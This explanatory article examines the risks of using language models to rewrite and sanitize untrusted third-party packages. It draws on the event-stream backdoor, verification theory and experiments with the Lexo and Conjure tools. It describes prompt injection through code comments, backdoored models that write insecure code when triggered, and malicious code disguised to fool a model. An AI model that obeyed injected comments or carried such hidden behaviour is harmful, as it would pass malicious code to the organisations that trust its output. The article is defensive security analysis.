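# Risks of using AI models to rewrite and sanitize untrusted third-party code

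## Why outside code is rewritten with AI, and what can go wrong

To rewrite outside code with AI, an organisation gives software that somebody else wrote to a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write prose and code. The organisation then runs the model's version instead of the original. Organisations do this to fix flaws, move old code into a safer programming language, or sanitize the code, which means removing anything malicious in it. Sanitizing matters most for untrusted third-party code, which is code from outside the organisation whose authors or contents it has no good reason to trust.

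Much of that code arrives as dependencies, which are outside software packages that a program needs in order to run, such as a library that compresses files. Programmers download packages from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, and most packages have dependencies of their own. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (Ding and Stevens, 2026) cites a measurement that one declared dependency brings in a median of 8 to 10 more. In *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security*, Cox counted 1,581 packages behind one fairly small program in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. *Our Software Dependency Problem* (Cox, 2019) points out that companies once bought software from known suppliers they could sue, whereas a package today often comes from a stranger on the internet.

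### The event-stream incident

Event-stream was a free npm package for handling streams of data, with about two million downloads a week in 2018. Its author, Dominic Tarr, maintained hundreds of packages. In the late summer of that year, a user named right9ctrl offered to help with event-stream, and Tarr handed over publishing rights. *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis et al., 2022) reconstructs what followed. Right9ctrl first made a series of harmless improvements. On 9 September, right9ctrl added a dependency on flatmap-stream, a small package that was still harmless and supplied a feature another user had requested in 2015. On 5 October, a new version of flatmap-stream appeared with malicious code inside. Because event-stream accepted any compatible version, new installations picked it up automatically.

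The new flatmap-stream still did its advertised job, but it also contained hidden code that acted only when developers built a release of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet program. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*, this code altered the finished program to collect account details and private keys (the secrets that control the money) from wallets holding more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. Copay's developers had not chosen event-stream directly. *NodeShield* (2025) reports that Copay used the package npm-run-all, which used ps-tree, which used event-stream, which used flatmap-stream. Copay versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 reached the public with the malicious code in them.

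The event-stream backdoor was discovered by accident. On 29 October a developer reported an odd warning about an outdated function in an unrelated tool, and three weeks later another user worked out where the warning came from. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) reports that the attack had by then run for 46 days and that the amount stolen is unclear. The security company Snyk put the number of downloads at 8 million. Without that warning, the package would probably have gone unnoticed for a long time, according to Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018).

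This was a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they obtain from someone else. It used a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone places in software on purpose to gain unauthorised access or effects. The condition that activates the hidden behaviour is its trigger, in this case the building of a Copay release. A vulnerability is any flaw that an attacker can exploit, whether or not someone put it there on purpose, and most vulnerabilities are accidents. Cox gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw researchers discovered in 2014 that let outsiders read pieces of memory from web servers that used the OpenSSL library. It came from a coding mistake. In the xz attack of 2024, however, someone had taken control of a compression project and planted a backdoor that reached the remote-login program of some Linux systems.

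The distinction matters for rewriting because a backdoor, unlike an accidental flaw, has usually been written with inspection in mind. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) analysed 174 malicious packages from real attacks between 2015 and 2019, and observed that attackers disguise their code from both human readers and analysis tools.

Such attacks have since grown much larger. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that a self-spreading program hit more than 400 npm packages in August 2026, with two billion monthly installs between them. *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* (EconoTimes) describes a study by the data company Databricks of about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. Legitimate packages that attackers had taken over made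 up 7% of the sample but more than 99% of the recorded download exposure, so using only well-known packages is weak protection.

### The case for rewriting

The usual defences do badly against attacks like event-stream, according to Arvanitis and colleagues. A static analyser, which examines code for flaws without running it, would probably have missed the attack because much of the malicious code was encrypted. Such tools also tend to analyse the development copy of a package, and the malicious version existed only on the npm registry. Running the package under observation would very likely have revealed nothing either, since the malicious code activated only in a real Copay release on the live Bitcoin network. Checking dependencies against a list of known vulnerabilities cannot detect an attack that nobody has reported yet.

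That leaves reading the code, but no team can carefully read 1,581 packages and reread them at every update. Model labour, however, is cheap. In *Software Supply Chains are Dead*, Singla and Davis (2026) argue that attacks have raised the cost of relying on outside packages while AI has lowered the cost of writing one's own. When they needed a converter between two formats for mathematical notation, they disliked the existing packages' licensing and the extra software those packages required, so they asked Anthropic's model Claude to write one. The work took an hour and produced about 1,400 lines of code, plus tests.

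Their larger trial covered nine JavaScript packages, each in 20 projects that used it. An AI agent removed the package from each project and wrote a local replacement for the parts in use. In 166 of the 180 cases, the project still passed every check it had passed before, such as tests and builds. The replacements also exposed 93% fewer functions, which leaves less for attackers to exploit and reviewers to read. Ding and Stevens built 44 Python modules with AI help, most of them replacements for popular libraries, and allowed no outside dependencies. This eliminated 88 indirect packages controlled by 128 PyPI accounts, any of which an attacker might have taken over.

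Practitioners have started doing the same. Hansen (2026), in *Removing 3rd Party CVEs*, describes a tool that uses a coding model to find and replace a project's outside libraries. In one test on Hansen's own project, it rewrote 14 of 18 modules, and fixing the visible bugs took six more prompts. This is a security company's blog post about a single codebase, so it provides little evidence of how safe the results are.

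A project that replaces a popular package with its own version also stops receiving the fixes that other people make to the package, and Singla and Davis warn that somebody has to keep watching the original for security fixes and decide which apply. Tightly confining each package is an alternative to rewriting as a defence against hidden code. Arvanitis and colleagues thought it would probably have stopped the event-stream attack, since a package that only transforms data has no reason to touch files, and *NodeShield* describes a test in which a confinement system of this sort blocked the attack.

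### Four kinds of rewrite

Rewrites vary widely in how much of the original code they keep. A patch changes a few lines to remove a particular flaw. CodeMender, an AI agent from Google, writes such patches. The rest of the code stays the same, including any backdoor that nobody has noticed.

Refactoring reorganises code, usually to make it easier to read or maintain, without changing what the program does. The ideal is behavioural equivalence, meaning that the old and new programs give the same outputs and effects for every input and environment considered. This ideal conflicts with sanitizing, because a rewrite equivalent to the original in every environment would also preserve its malicious behaviour, such as stealing from Copay users.

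The main security reason to translate a program into another language is memory safety. Languages such as C let a program read or write memory it should not touch, which Rust and some other languages largely prevent. Cox judges that a mistake like Heartbleed would have been nearly impossible in a memory-safe language with proper bounds checks. For this reason, the Great Refactor project aims to move important open-source code to Rust with AI. Czarniak (2026) writes in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, a guide from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, that models can take over most of the work from engineers, but that fully automated translation is not yet a turn-key solution. Translation protects much less against backdoors. Flatmap-stream was written in JavaScript, which is already memory-safe, and its malicious code did exactly what its author intended, so a faithful translation would still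 have carried out the theft.

Regeneration departs furthest from the original code. The model writes new code from a description or record of what the old code does, without copying it. *Lexo* (Lamprou, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this using recorded inputs and outputs. In the event-stream attack, the malicious package returned correct results to the programs that called it and carried out the theft separately. A record of ordinary inputs and results would therefore capture the package's useful function but no trace of the theft. Arvanitis and colleagues concluded that regeneration would likely have worked in that case.

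How much behaviour a regenerated version should keep is a design choice. Some systems try to reproduce a whole package. Singla and Davis aim only at the part that one project uses, and write the condition as

$$\pi_{O_R}(L) \equiv \pi_{O_R}(P)$$

Here $P$ is the original package, $L$ is the local replacement, and $O_R$ is the set of calls, inputs, settings and tests through which project $R$ uses the package. The symbol $\pi$ restricts a program's behaviour to what the project can observe through $O_R$. Two programs can satisfy the condition and still differ everywhere else, so the replacement can omit a backdoor. It can also omit legitimate behaviour that no test or recorded input exercises. The 14 unsuccessful replacements in the trial mostly handled common cases correctly but failed on details such as the ordering of pre-release version numbers. The projects' own tests exposed those errors,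 but less thorough tests would have missed them.

Real tools do not always fit one category. Hansen's tool has the model study how a project uses the old library before it writes the replacement, which may be new code or close to a copy. Hansen acknowledges that, in the worst case, the flawed code survives almost unchanged under a new name, and tools that look for known flaws by package name can no longer find it.

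### Help or gate

One way an organisation can use any of these rewrites is to treat the model's output as a proposal that others test and judge. Czarniak recommends allowing the agent only to submit a proposed change. The project then runs its tests and replays the original exploit to confirm that it no longer works, and an engineer reviews the change before it is merged. Singla and Davis likewise favour human-reviewed replacement of narrow, stable dependencies over automatic removal.

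The other way is to use the rewrite as a security gate. A company might, for example, require a model to rewrite every outside package before it goes into a product, and then treat every rewritten package as clean. Lamprou and colleagues make a similar proposal when they suggest regenerating all dependencies at release checkpoints.

The same error does more harm when a model decides which code gets through than when it only assists reviewers. If an assisting model overlooks a backdoor, the organisation is roughly where it was before, with its other defences still running, whereas if the model is the gate, people later in the process have stopped looking. Hansen's renamed library is a small example, since the compliance team sees that the old package is gone and records the problem as solved. An assisting model can also become the gate without anyone deciding that it should, for instance when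 a busy reviewer approves whatever it proposes.

### How a rewrite can fail

The most direct failure is that harmful code survives the rewrite. The model may not recognise it, or may mistake it for a feature and preserve it. Accidental vulnerabilities can survive in the same way, but a backdoor's author can also test disguises against a model in advance. The risk depends on the type of rewrite, because a patch leaves most of the old code unchanged, while a regenerated version carries over only what is in the description or record it is generated from.

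A rewrite can also add a flaw that the original did not have, even with no attacker involved. Old code often contains checks that look odd but were added because something once went wrong, and a model that removes one may create a vulnerability while every test still passes. Czarniak warns that AI-written patches can break a program's logic even after tests and human review, and advises keeping a way to return to the previous version. This risk matters most for packages that were sound to begin with, because a rewrite has few flaws to remove from them and can still do harm.

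Text in the code can also mislead the model. Programmers leave comments, which are notes for human readers that have no effect when the program runs. A language model reads these along with the code, and a comment may contain a false claim that a dangerous passage is safe or an instruction to ignore a flaw. When a model wrongly treats text in its input as instructions or as trustworthy, this is called prompt injection. Czarniak therefore advises security teams to treat the codebase as untrusted input, even for an internal scan. Conventional analysers mostly skip comments, so this weakness comes largely from using a model.

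Finally, someone may have tampered with the model so that it writes insecure code, either in general or only when something triggers it. The rewritten version can then be dangerous even if the outside package was clean. Lamprou and colleagues explicitly assume that the model belongs to the trusted base, meaning the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold. Attackers have already used a security tool to get in. In March 2026, a version of LiteLLM, a Python package, reached PyPI with code that stole passwords and keys. According to Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, the attack seems to have begun with Trivy, a security scanner that the LiteLLM project ran automatically. The compromised scanner probably gave the attackers the credentials they needed to publish under LiteLLM's name. Trivy only inspects code, whereas a model that rewrites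 every dependency also writes the code that the organisation runs.

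## What theory says about checking a rewrite

An organisation that uses AI rewrites as a security gate cannot have a checker that always answers correctly whether a rewritten package is safe. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. The theorem applies to questions about what a program does when it runs, not how its text looks. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can determine correctly for every program whether it has the property. Computer scientists call such questions undecidable, and they include whether a program ever leaks a password and whether two programs behave identically.

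### Why no checker is always right

No checker can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave the same, because it could then be used to solve the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program eventually finishes or runs forever. For any program A that only calculates, and any input for it, someone could write a second program that accepts a number $n$, runs A on the chosen input, ignores the result and then returns $n^2$. This program squares numbers if A finishes and never returns anything if A runs forever, so comparing it with an ordinary squaring program would reveal whether A finishes. If the last step sends a password to a stranger instead of returning $n^2$, the same argument rules out a perfect backdoor detector.

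*Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) gives a shorter argument that no program can perfectly detect viruses, which are programs that infect other programs. Given any detector, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other programs only if the answer is "not a virus", so either answer is wrong.

Using a language model does not avoid this limit, as *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) acknowledges about its own system for checking models' claims about code. But the theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. People can still establish that a particular package is safe, and a checker can be useful even if it sometimes gives up. A gate can also be designed to never pass code with a precisely defined kind of harm, if it is allowed to reject some harmless code.

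### What remains possible

*A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026) found that all six models it tested struggled to preserve behaviour, even when explicitly told to avoid unsafe changes. A tester can check a rewrite on every possible input if there are few enough. A function that takes one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a computer can run a fast function on all of them. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, so the tester has to use a sample. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) does this, replacing equivalence with agreement on a finite set of generated tests.

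Agreement on a sample of inputs is reasonable evidence against mistakes that affect many inputs, but poor evidence against a backdoor, because the backdoor's author can choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to hit. Even testing every input would not have exposed the event-stream backdoor, because its trigger was not an input to the package.

Another option is to accept only programs that are simple enough to analyse completely. Linux does this with eBPF, a system for running small add-on programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) describes how a verifier explores all of a program's paths before the program may run, using symbols in place of particular input values. The verifier also rejects some safe programs. *Keel* (2026), a paper on proof checking in Linux, gives the example of a program that writes one record into an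 800-byte space and a second record into whatever space remains. The verifier rejects this program even though the two records cannot overrun the space. Ordinary npm packages can loop without limit and load more code as they run, so few would pass a check this strict.

The supplier can also send a proof with the code. In Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code*, the recipient publishes a safety policy that states exactly what outside code may do, the supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys the policy, and the recipient runs a simple checker on the proof. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) explains that a checker can conclusively accept a valid proof and reject an invalid one, even though no procedure can decide for every program whether it obeys the policy. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, the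 check usually fails, and if it passes, the altered program still obeys the policy.

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, attached safety proofs to small programs that filter network traffic. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the main difficulty was producing the proofs. Newer systems for Linux combine proofs with the eBPF verifier. *Keel* describes one in which, when the verifier cannot settle a safety question, the kernel sends it to a solver outside the kernel and checks the proof the solver returns.

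The recipient does not need to trust whoever wrote the code or the proof, so an AI model could write both. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) treats its coding agent as an unreliable producer for this reason. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, and a human reviewed only the specifications.

### Deciding which behaviour is wanted

Sanitizing code requires a specification, which states what the program should and should not do. A fully equivalent rewrite would keep any backdoor, so someone has to say which behaviour is wanted, and this can't be determined from the code alone. The textbook *Computer Security and the Internet* gives the example of SSH server software, which lets people log in to a computer remotely. Administrators install it deliberately, but the same software counts as malware when an attacker installs it for secret access. If $P$ is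 the original package, $P'$ the rewrite and $S$ the specification, the goal of sanitizing is therefore for $P'$ to satisfy $S$, not to be equivalent to $P$.

Some specifications are easy to write, such as a ban on file and network access for a package that only transforms data. If a package has to send data, the rule must distinguish proper destinations from improper ones. A rule about files and networks also does not stop a backdoor that makes a login library accept one extra password, because the backdoor only has to return "yes" instead of "no". To exclude it, someone has to specify exactly who may log in.

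A record of the package's past behaviour is an easier substitute, but someone must still choose what goes into it. That choice becomes more prominent when AI can write code with little effort. In a mailing-list post titled *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, Jones (2026) discussed a project that produced five implementations of one 23,000-line specification, and remarked that the problem of correctness had shifted from the code to the specification.

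### The model as part of the trusted base

A careful review helps only if it covers the code that runs. Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into an executable, the form that the computer runs. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed that a tampered compiler can put a backdoor into a program whose source code is clean. He concluded that no amount of reading source code can show that a program is safe if the tool that processes it is untrusted. He noted that the attack could have used any program that handles other programs, not just a compiler.

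A rewriting model is a program of this kind. When an organisation runs the model's version of a package, reviewing the original no longer shows that the code in use is safe. The model becomes part of the trusted base, along with the compiler, as Lamprou and colleagues assume for their own system. The organisation has one advantage over Thompson's victims, because a model produces source code that people and static analysers can examine, while a compiler produces machine code that hardly anyone reads. It loses that advantage if it assumes the rewritten code is clean and doesn't examine it.

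A language model is harder to inspect than a compiler. McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, points out that analysts can examine a compiler's executable for malicious behaviour, but nobody has a reliable way to search a language model's vast tables of numbers for hidden behaviour.

### Why Wheeler's check works for compilers

Thompson's problem has a good solution for compilers. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) developed and formally proved a way to check whether a compiler's executable matches its source code. In the simplest case, the developers have used the compiler to compile its own source code, $s_A$, into the executable $c_A$. The person checking them also needs a different compiler, $c_T$, that they have good reason to trust.

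The checker first compiles $s_A$ with $c_T$. This gives a working copy of the compiler, although its machine code will probably differ from $c_A$ because $c_T$ translates in its own way. The checker then uses the copy to compile $s_A$ again. If $c_A$ is honest, it and the copy follow the same source code, so they must produce the same output from the same input. The final result should therefore match $c_A$ bit for bit:

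$$c(s_A,\; c(s_A, c_T)) = c_A$$

$c(s, k)$ means the executable that compiler $k$ produces from source code $s$. An attacker would have to subvert both compilers to hide a backdoor from this test. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the large industrial compiler GCC and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source code, so somebody still has to check the source code for malicious content.

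### Why it carries over poorly to models

The method requires a compiler that gives the same output every time, but language models usually choose their output partly at random. Even with the randomness turned off, a small change to the prompt or an update by the provider can change the resulting code, as tianpan.co's *LLM-as-Compiler Is a Metaphor Your Codebase Can't Survive* (2026) points out. An organisation can reduce the variation by running a fixed copy of a model with fixed settings, but a tampered model would repeat its tampered output just as reliably.

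A more basic problem is that a package has no single correct rewrite. Two models will usually return different code even if neither has tampered with it, so a mismatch is not evidence of tampering. The alternative is to compare how the rewrites behave. McDanel proposes checking models against one another. This resembles N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program independently and the system takes the majority answer.

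N-version programming works best if the versions fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers each write a version of the same missile-defence program, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Wheeler argued that this does not undermine the compiler check, because two compilers are extremely unlikely to contain the same self-perpetuating backdoor by accident, and they only have to agree on one input, the compiler's source code. Rewritten packages have to work on any input their users might give them, so shared errors matter much more.

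In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents, running 48 AI-written programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake of computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Using different programming languages or agents did not remove the overlap. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

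Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across twelve models and 224 programming problems. Majority voting among five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the versions had failed independently. When all the versions came from the same model, the share was below 30%.

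Models that judge work also make some of the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for correlated measurements gives the same result: $10/(1 + 9 \times 0.21) \approx 3.5$. Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

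All these experiments measured unintentional errors. A second model from an unrelated developer is probably a better safeguard against tampering, since an attacker would have to compromise both models. It is a weaker safeguard against a disguised backdoor in the original package, because the same disguise may work on both.

### The break-even rate

Every practical rewriter makes mistakes, so its value depends on how much harm it removes compared with how much it adds. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one of 1,000 packages is malicious, and that the rewriter removes malicious code 90% of the time but adds an exploitable flaw to 1% of all packages. On average, it would remove malicious code from 0.9 packages and add flaws to 10.

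Let $p$ be the share of packages that are malicious, $r$ the share of those that the rewriter cleans, and $a$ the share of all packages to which it adds a flaw. If a backdoor and a flaw are equally harmful, the rewriter breaks even when

$$a = pr = 0.001 \times 0.9 = 0.0009$$

That is 0.09%, or about one added flaw per 1,100 packages. The hypothetical rewriter adds flaws about 11 times too often. Better detection would barely help, because malicious packages are so rare. Even a rewriter that removed every backdoor would have to keep added flaws to at most 0.1% of packages.

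The harms are unlikely to be equal, however. A backdoor's author already knows how to use it, whereas an accidental flaw does damage only if an attacker finds it. The rewrite may also remove some old accidental flaws. Let $k$ be the harm of a backdoor relative to that of a flaw, $q$ the average number of old exploitable flaws per package, and $s$ the share of those that the rewrite removes. If old and new flaws are equally harmful, the break-even rate becomes

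$$a = prk + qs$$

Suppose the 1,000 packages contain 50 old flaws and the rewrite removes a fifth of them. Those 10 removals alone offset the 10 new flaws. The table shows how the highest tolerable rate of added flaws changes.

| Harm of a backdoor relative to a flaw | Break-even rate if no old flaws are removed | Break-even rate if 10 old flaws are removed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.09% | 1.09% |
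| 10 times | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| 100 times | 9% | 10% |

If the hypothetical rewriter removes no old flaws, it does more good than harm only if a backdoor is more than about 11 times as harmful as a flaw. The actual ratio differs between organisations. For example, the event-stream backdoor was disastrous for some Copay users but did nothing in most other programs that contained it.

The calculation also assumes that nobody would have caught the backdoor without the rewrite. If reviewers would have caught half of all backdoors but stop looking once the gate is in place, the gate stops only 0.4 more backdoors per 1,000 packages than the reviewers would have. With equal harms and no old flaws removed, the break-even rate then drops to 0.04%. It drops further if attackers learn which disguises the rewriter misses, because the rewriter will then remove fewer than 90% of backdoors.

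Choosing which packages to rewrite can help an organisation remove more backdoors for each flaw it introduces. If an initial screening flags 100 packages and 10 of them are malicious, the same rewriter removes 9 backdoors and adds one flaw.

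## Experiments on removing malicious code from packages

The most direct test of sanitizing code with AI used Lexo, the regeneration system that Lamprou and colleagues first published in October 2025. They ran it on ten packages, nearly all of them malicious, and found no malicious code in the new versions. Lexo does not try to find the malicious code, and the model that writes the new version is never given the old source.

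### How Lexo works

Lexo handles a package one function at a time. It first gives the function's source code to a language model and asks for inputs that test the function thoroughly, including unusual ones and ones that should cause errors. The model may add comments to these inputs, but Lexo deletes them because they could carry a description of the malicious behaviour into later steps.

Lexo then runs the original function on each input in an isolated environment, where malicious code cannot harm the host computer. It stores each input with the value the function returned, or with the error message if the function failed. It also measures coverage, the share of the function's code that the inputs execute. If coverage is below 100%, Lexo prompts the model for more inputs. It makes at most three attempts, then continues with the records it has.

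A separate instance of the model receives these input-output pairs but no source code. It first describes in plain English a method that would produce the recorded outputs. The model then gets this description, the pairs and the package's name, and writes the new function. Lexo runs the new function on every recorded input and compares the results with the recorded outputs. If any differ, the model can revise its code up to three times. If some still differ after that, Lexo discards the code and reports a failure. If the original developers wrote tests, the new version must also pass all of them.

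The rewrite leaves out malicious code because the records cannot include side effects, which are anything a function does besides returning a result, such as reading a file or contacting a server. The model that writes the new code therefore receives no information about a theft carried out through side effects, however well the attacker disguised it. The model that proposes the inputs does read the source, but it passes on only the inputs.

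### The flatmap-stream example

Lamprou and colleagues illustrate the process with a reconstruction of flatmap-stream, the package that carried the event-stream backdoor. After three rounds, Lexo had 13 input-output pairs that covered 74% of the code. One input was a function that adds 1 to a number, and the matching output was a stream object. None of the inputs activated the backdoor.

The new version reproduced all 13 outputs and passed all five tests in event-stream's test suite. The researchers read the code and found that it contained the advertised feature but not the code for the theft. Regeneration cost about $0.10. The paper is inconsistent about the time, giving a little over ten minutes in total but 30 seconds for the first stage and 90 seconds for the second.

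Low coverage is usually a weakness in testing, but it helped here because the backdoor was in code that never ran. A legitimate feature could be lost in the same way, and the main protection against that is the developers' five tests, which do not check very much.

### Results on malicious packages

Some of the ten packages came from publicised incidents, and others came from the Backstabber's Knife Collection of real malicious packages. The researchers built the rest to get past a model looking for malicious code.

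Lexo removed malicious code from ctx, a small Python package that makes dictionary entries easier to read. A compromised release contained an extra function that sent the computer's environment variables, settings that often include passwords, to a remote server. Lexo's version keeps this function, but it does nothing. Lexo also cleaned strong_password, a Ruby package that measures password strength. Its compromised release downloaded and ran an attacker's code, but only on live websites. Lexo replaced the function responsible with one that returns an empty value. Lexo also cleaned leetlog, which printed coloured text and secretly gave an attacker remote login access.

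Left-pad, also among the ten, was never malicious. Its removal from npm in 2016 broke many projects, and the researchers included it to show that Lexo can replace a package that disappears. That leaves at most nine tests of removal. Even if those nine were a random sample of malicious packages, nine successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% at the usual 95% confidence level, since

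$$1 - 0.05^{1/9} \approx 0.28$$

The tested packages were not a random sample, because they excluded any that were too large or complicated for Lexo to process. The researchers judged the results by reading the new code themselves. That is fairly reliable for such short functions, but they had designed the system and knew what each package had contained.

### Results on harmless packages

A tool that removes malicious code also has to leave legitimate packages working. Lamprou and colleagues ran Lexo on 147 harmless packages from npm, PyPI and RubyGems (the main registry for Ruby), and repeated the trial with four language models.

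| Model | Matched the records and passed the developers' tests | Matched the records but failed the tests | Did not match the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 15 | 129 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35 | 14 | 98 |
| GPT-4o | 59 | 43 | 45 |
| GPT-5 mini | 86 | 18 | 43 |

With GPT-5 mini, the best of the four models, Lexo produced working replacements for 86 packages (59%), all of which also passed the researchers' own inspection. For 18 of the other 61, the new code matched every record and only the developers' tests revealed a mistake, although the paper describes all 61 as packages that Lexo recognised as beyond its abilities. About one in six of the versions that matched their records were therefore faulty. This reliance on tests matters for untrusted code because many small packages have few tests, and an attacker who controls a package may control its tests too.

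Lexo had the most trouble with complicated text processing, harder mathematics and functions that take or return other functions. It also missed unusual cases in packages that check the type of a value. On 17 packages that mostly process text, Lexo succeeded with 5, while Harp, an earlier system by some of the same researchers, succeeded with 14. Harp searches for a matching program instead of using a language model. Its search is limited to a small language built for this kind of task, so it works on far fewer types of package.

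The records account for most of Lexo's success. When the researchers withheld them, the number of working packages fell from 86 to 27. Leaving out the plain-English description reduced the number to 62, and hiding the package's name made no difference. The model may have succeeded on those 27 because their purpose was easy to guess or because it had seen their code in training. Many of the 147 packages are very popular, so Lexo might do worse on obscure ones.

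Regeneration took 31 minutes on average and cost less than $0.10 per package. Cox counted 1,581 packages that one Kubernetes program depends on, and regenerating them all would cost under $160 if Lexo could handle them. The regenerated packages ran less than 0.1% slower than the originals on average.

The researchers also checked the new version of each of the 147 packages for added flaws. They read the code, ran a static analyser that lists sensitive operations, and found no new vulnerabilities or malicious behaviour. This is encouraging, but 147 packages are too few to show that such flaws are rare enough for a gate. Finding none in 147 is compatible with a true rate of up to 2%, whereas the strictest break-even rate in the earlier hypothetical example was 0.09%. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 3,300 rewrites with no new flaws.

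### Asking a model to clean the source directly

A simpler method is to show a model the source code and ask it to remove anything malicious. Lamprou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 mini on the same malicious packages. It worked on the simple ones, such as string-compare, where the model copied the legitimate code and left out the rest. The cleaned versions passed the developers' tests, and they considered direct rewriting a viable alternative to Lexo for these packages.

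The model failed on a text-padding package that also downloaded code from a web address and ran it. Many legitimate programs download files, and nothing in the source showed that this download was harmful, so the model kept it. It also failed when the malicious code was in a compiled module. The model could read only the JavaScript that called the module, and it copied the call.

Disguised code caused further failures. The researchers altered leetlog and a malicious version of left-pad to make the harmful parts look legitimate, and GPT-5 mini neither recognised nor removed them. The older GPT-4o removed the malicious code from the original malicious version of flatmap-stream but kept it in a disguised version. Lexo removed the malicious code from the packages on which GPT-5 mini failed.

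The comparison is not quite even, because the two methods had different tasks. The direct prompt required GPT-5 mini to decide which behaviour was malicious and keep everything else. Lexo does not distinguish malicious from legitimate behaviour. Its records exclude all file and network access, so it would also have removed a legitimate download. A fairer test would tell the direct rewriter to leave out all file and network access, and would automatically reject any output that still contained it. The paper has no such test, so it is unclear how much of Lexo's advantage comes from hiding the source code and how much from the stricter rule.

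The paper also doesn't report how often direct cleaning succeeds over repeated attempts, and a newer or larger model might recognise more of the disguises. However, disguised code cannot mislead a model that never reads it, so hiding the source has an advantage that doesn't depend on the model's skill.

### What Lexo cannot handle

Lexo works only on functions that turn inputs into results without side effects, so it cannot handle database connectors or web servers. It targets packages that have no dependencies of their own, typically with about 150 lines or fewer. An optional check stops the process if a package reads the clock, opens files or contacts the network while Lexo is recording it.

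Lexo produced no working replacement for 41% of the harmless packages, even though most were small utilities. For a security gate, refusing a package is much better than passing a bad rewrite, but an organisation would still need another way to handle those packages. If it installed the originals, the gate would not protect it from them.

Lexo also offers little protection against malicious code that works through a function's result. If a login library accepts an attacker's extra password and that password is among the recorded inputs, the recorded result is a successful login, which the new version has to reproduce. The backdoor disappears only if the recorded inputs miss it. This is less likely because Lexo aims for full coverage, and the model choosing the inputs can read the source and tries to make every part of it run. Lamprou and colleagues state that their system is not designed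 to stop such attacks.

The researchers also assume that the language model is honest. Lexo's automatic checks compare results, so they would not detect a new version that returned the right values but also sent data to a third party. The researchers' manual inspection and static analyser could have caught this in their experiment, but an organisation using Lexo to screen packages would have to add such checks itself.

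### Replacing packages from a written specification

*Conjure* describes a system that writes new code without needing the old package. A developer writes a short specification of a function, including its name, its inputs, a description and a few examples of correct results. Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model running on the developer's own computer, then writes the function in Python. The paper names no author, institution or date, but it must date from 2026 or later because it uses a model from that year.

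Before anyone uses the function, Conjure checks its structure and rejects any code that imports other code, opens files or runs text as a program. This check addresses part of the problem that Lexo leaves to manual inspection, because it restricts what a dishonest model could write. Conjure then runs the specification's examples in a restricted environment with a five-second limit. If a check fails, Conjure sends the error to the model and has it try again, up to three attempts in total.

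On a benchmark of 100 specifications, the model succeeded with 70 on the first attempt. Within three attempts it succeeded with 87 of 99, and the paper does not explain the missing specification. The paper also lists 20 benchmark categories in one place and 12 in another. Of the functions that had passed their examples, only 60% also passed when the researchers tried 30 random inputs for each specification. That is about 52 functions, or roughly half the benchmark.

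The paper attributes these failures to unusual inputs, such as empty lists, and argues that they would usually cause a visible crash rather than a silent error. Some of the random inputs were also invalid for the function, so the 60% figure may be too pessimistic. Even so, the paper advises against using the generated code in safety-critical settings without further testing.

The paper's security claims are much stronger than its evidence. It estimates that Conjure would have prevented about 68% of roughly 3,800 Python supply-chain incidents between 2023 and 2025, including every incident involving a malicious package. This estimate assumes that a project using Conjure installs no packages at all, but the paper finds that Conjure could replace only 40% of the 50 most popular Python packages. An attacker could still use the others. The researchers did not test Conjure on any malicious package.

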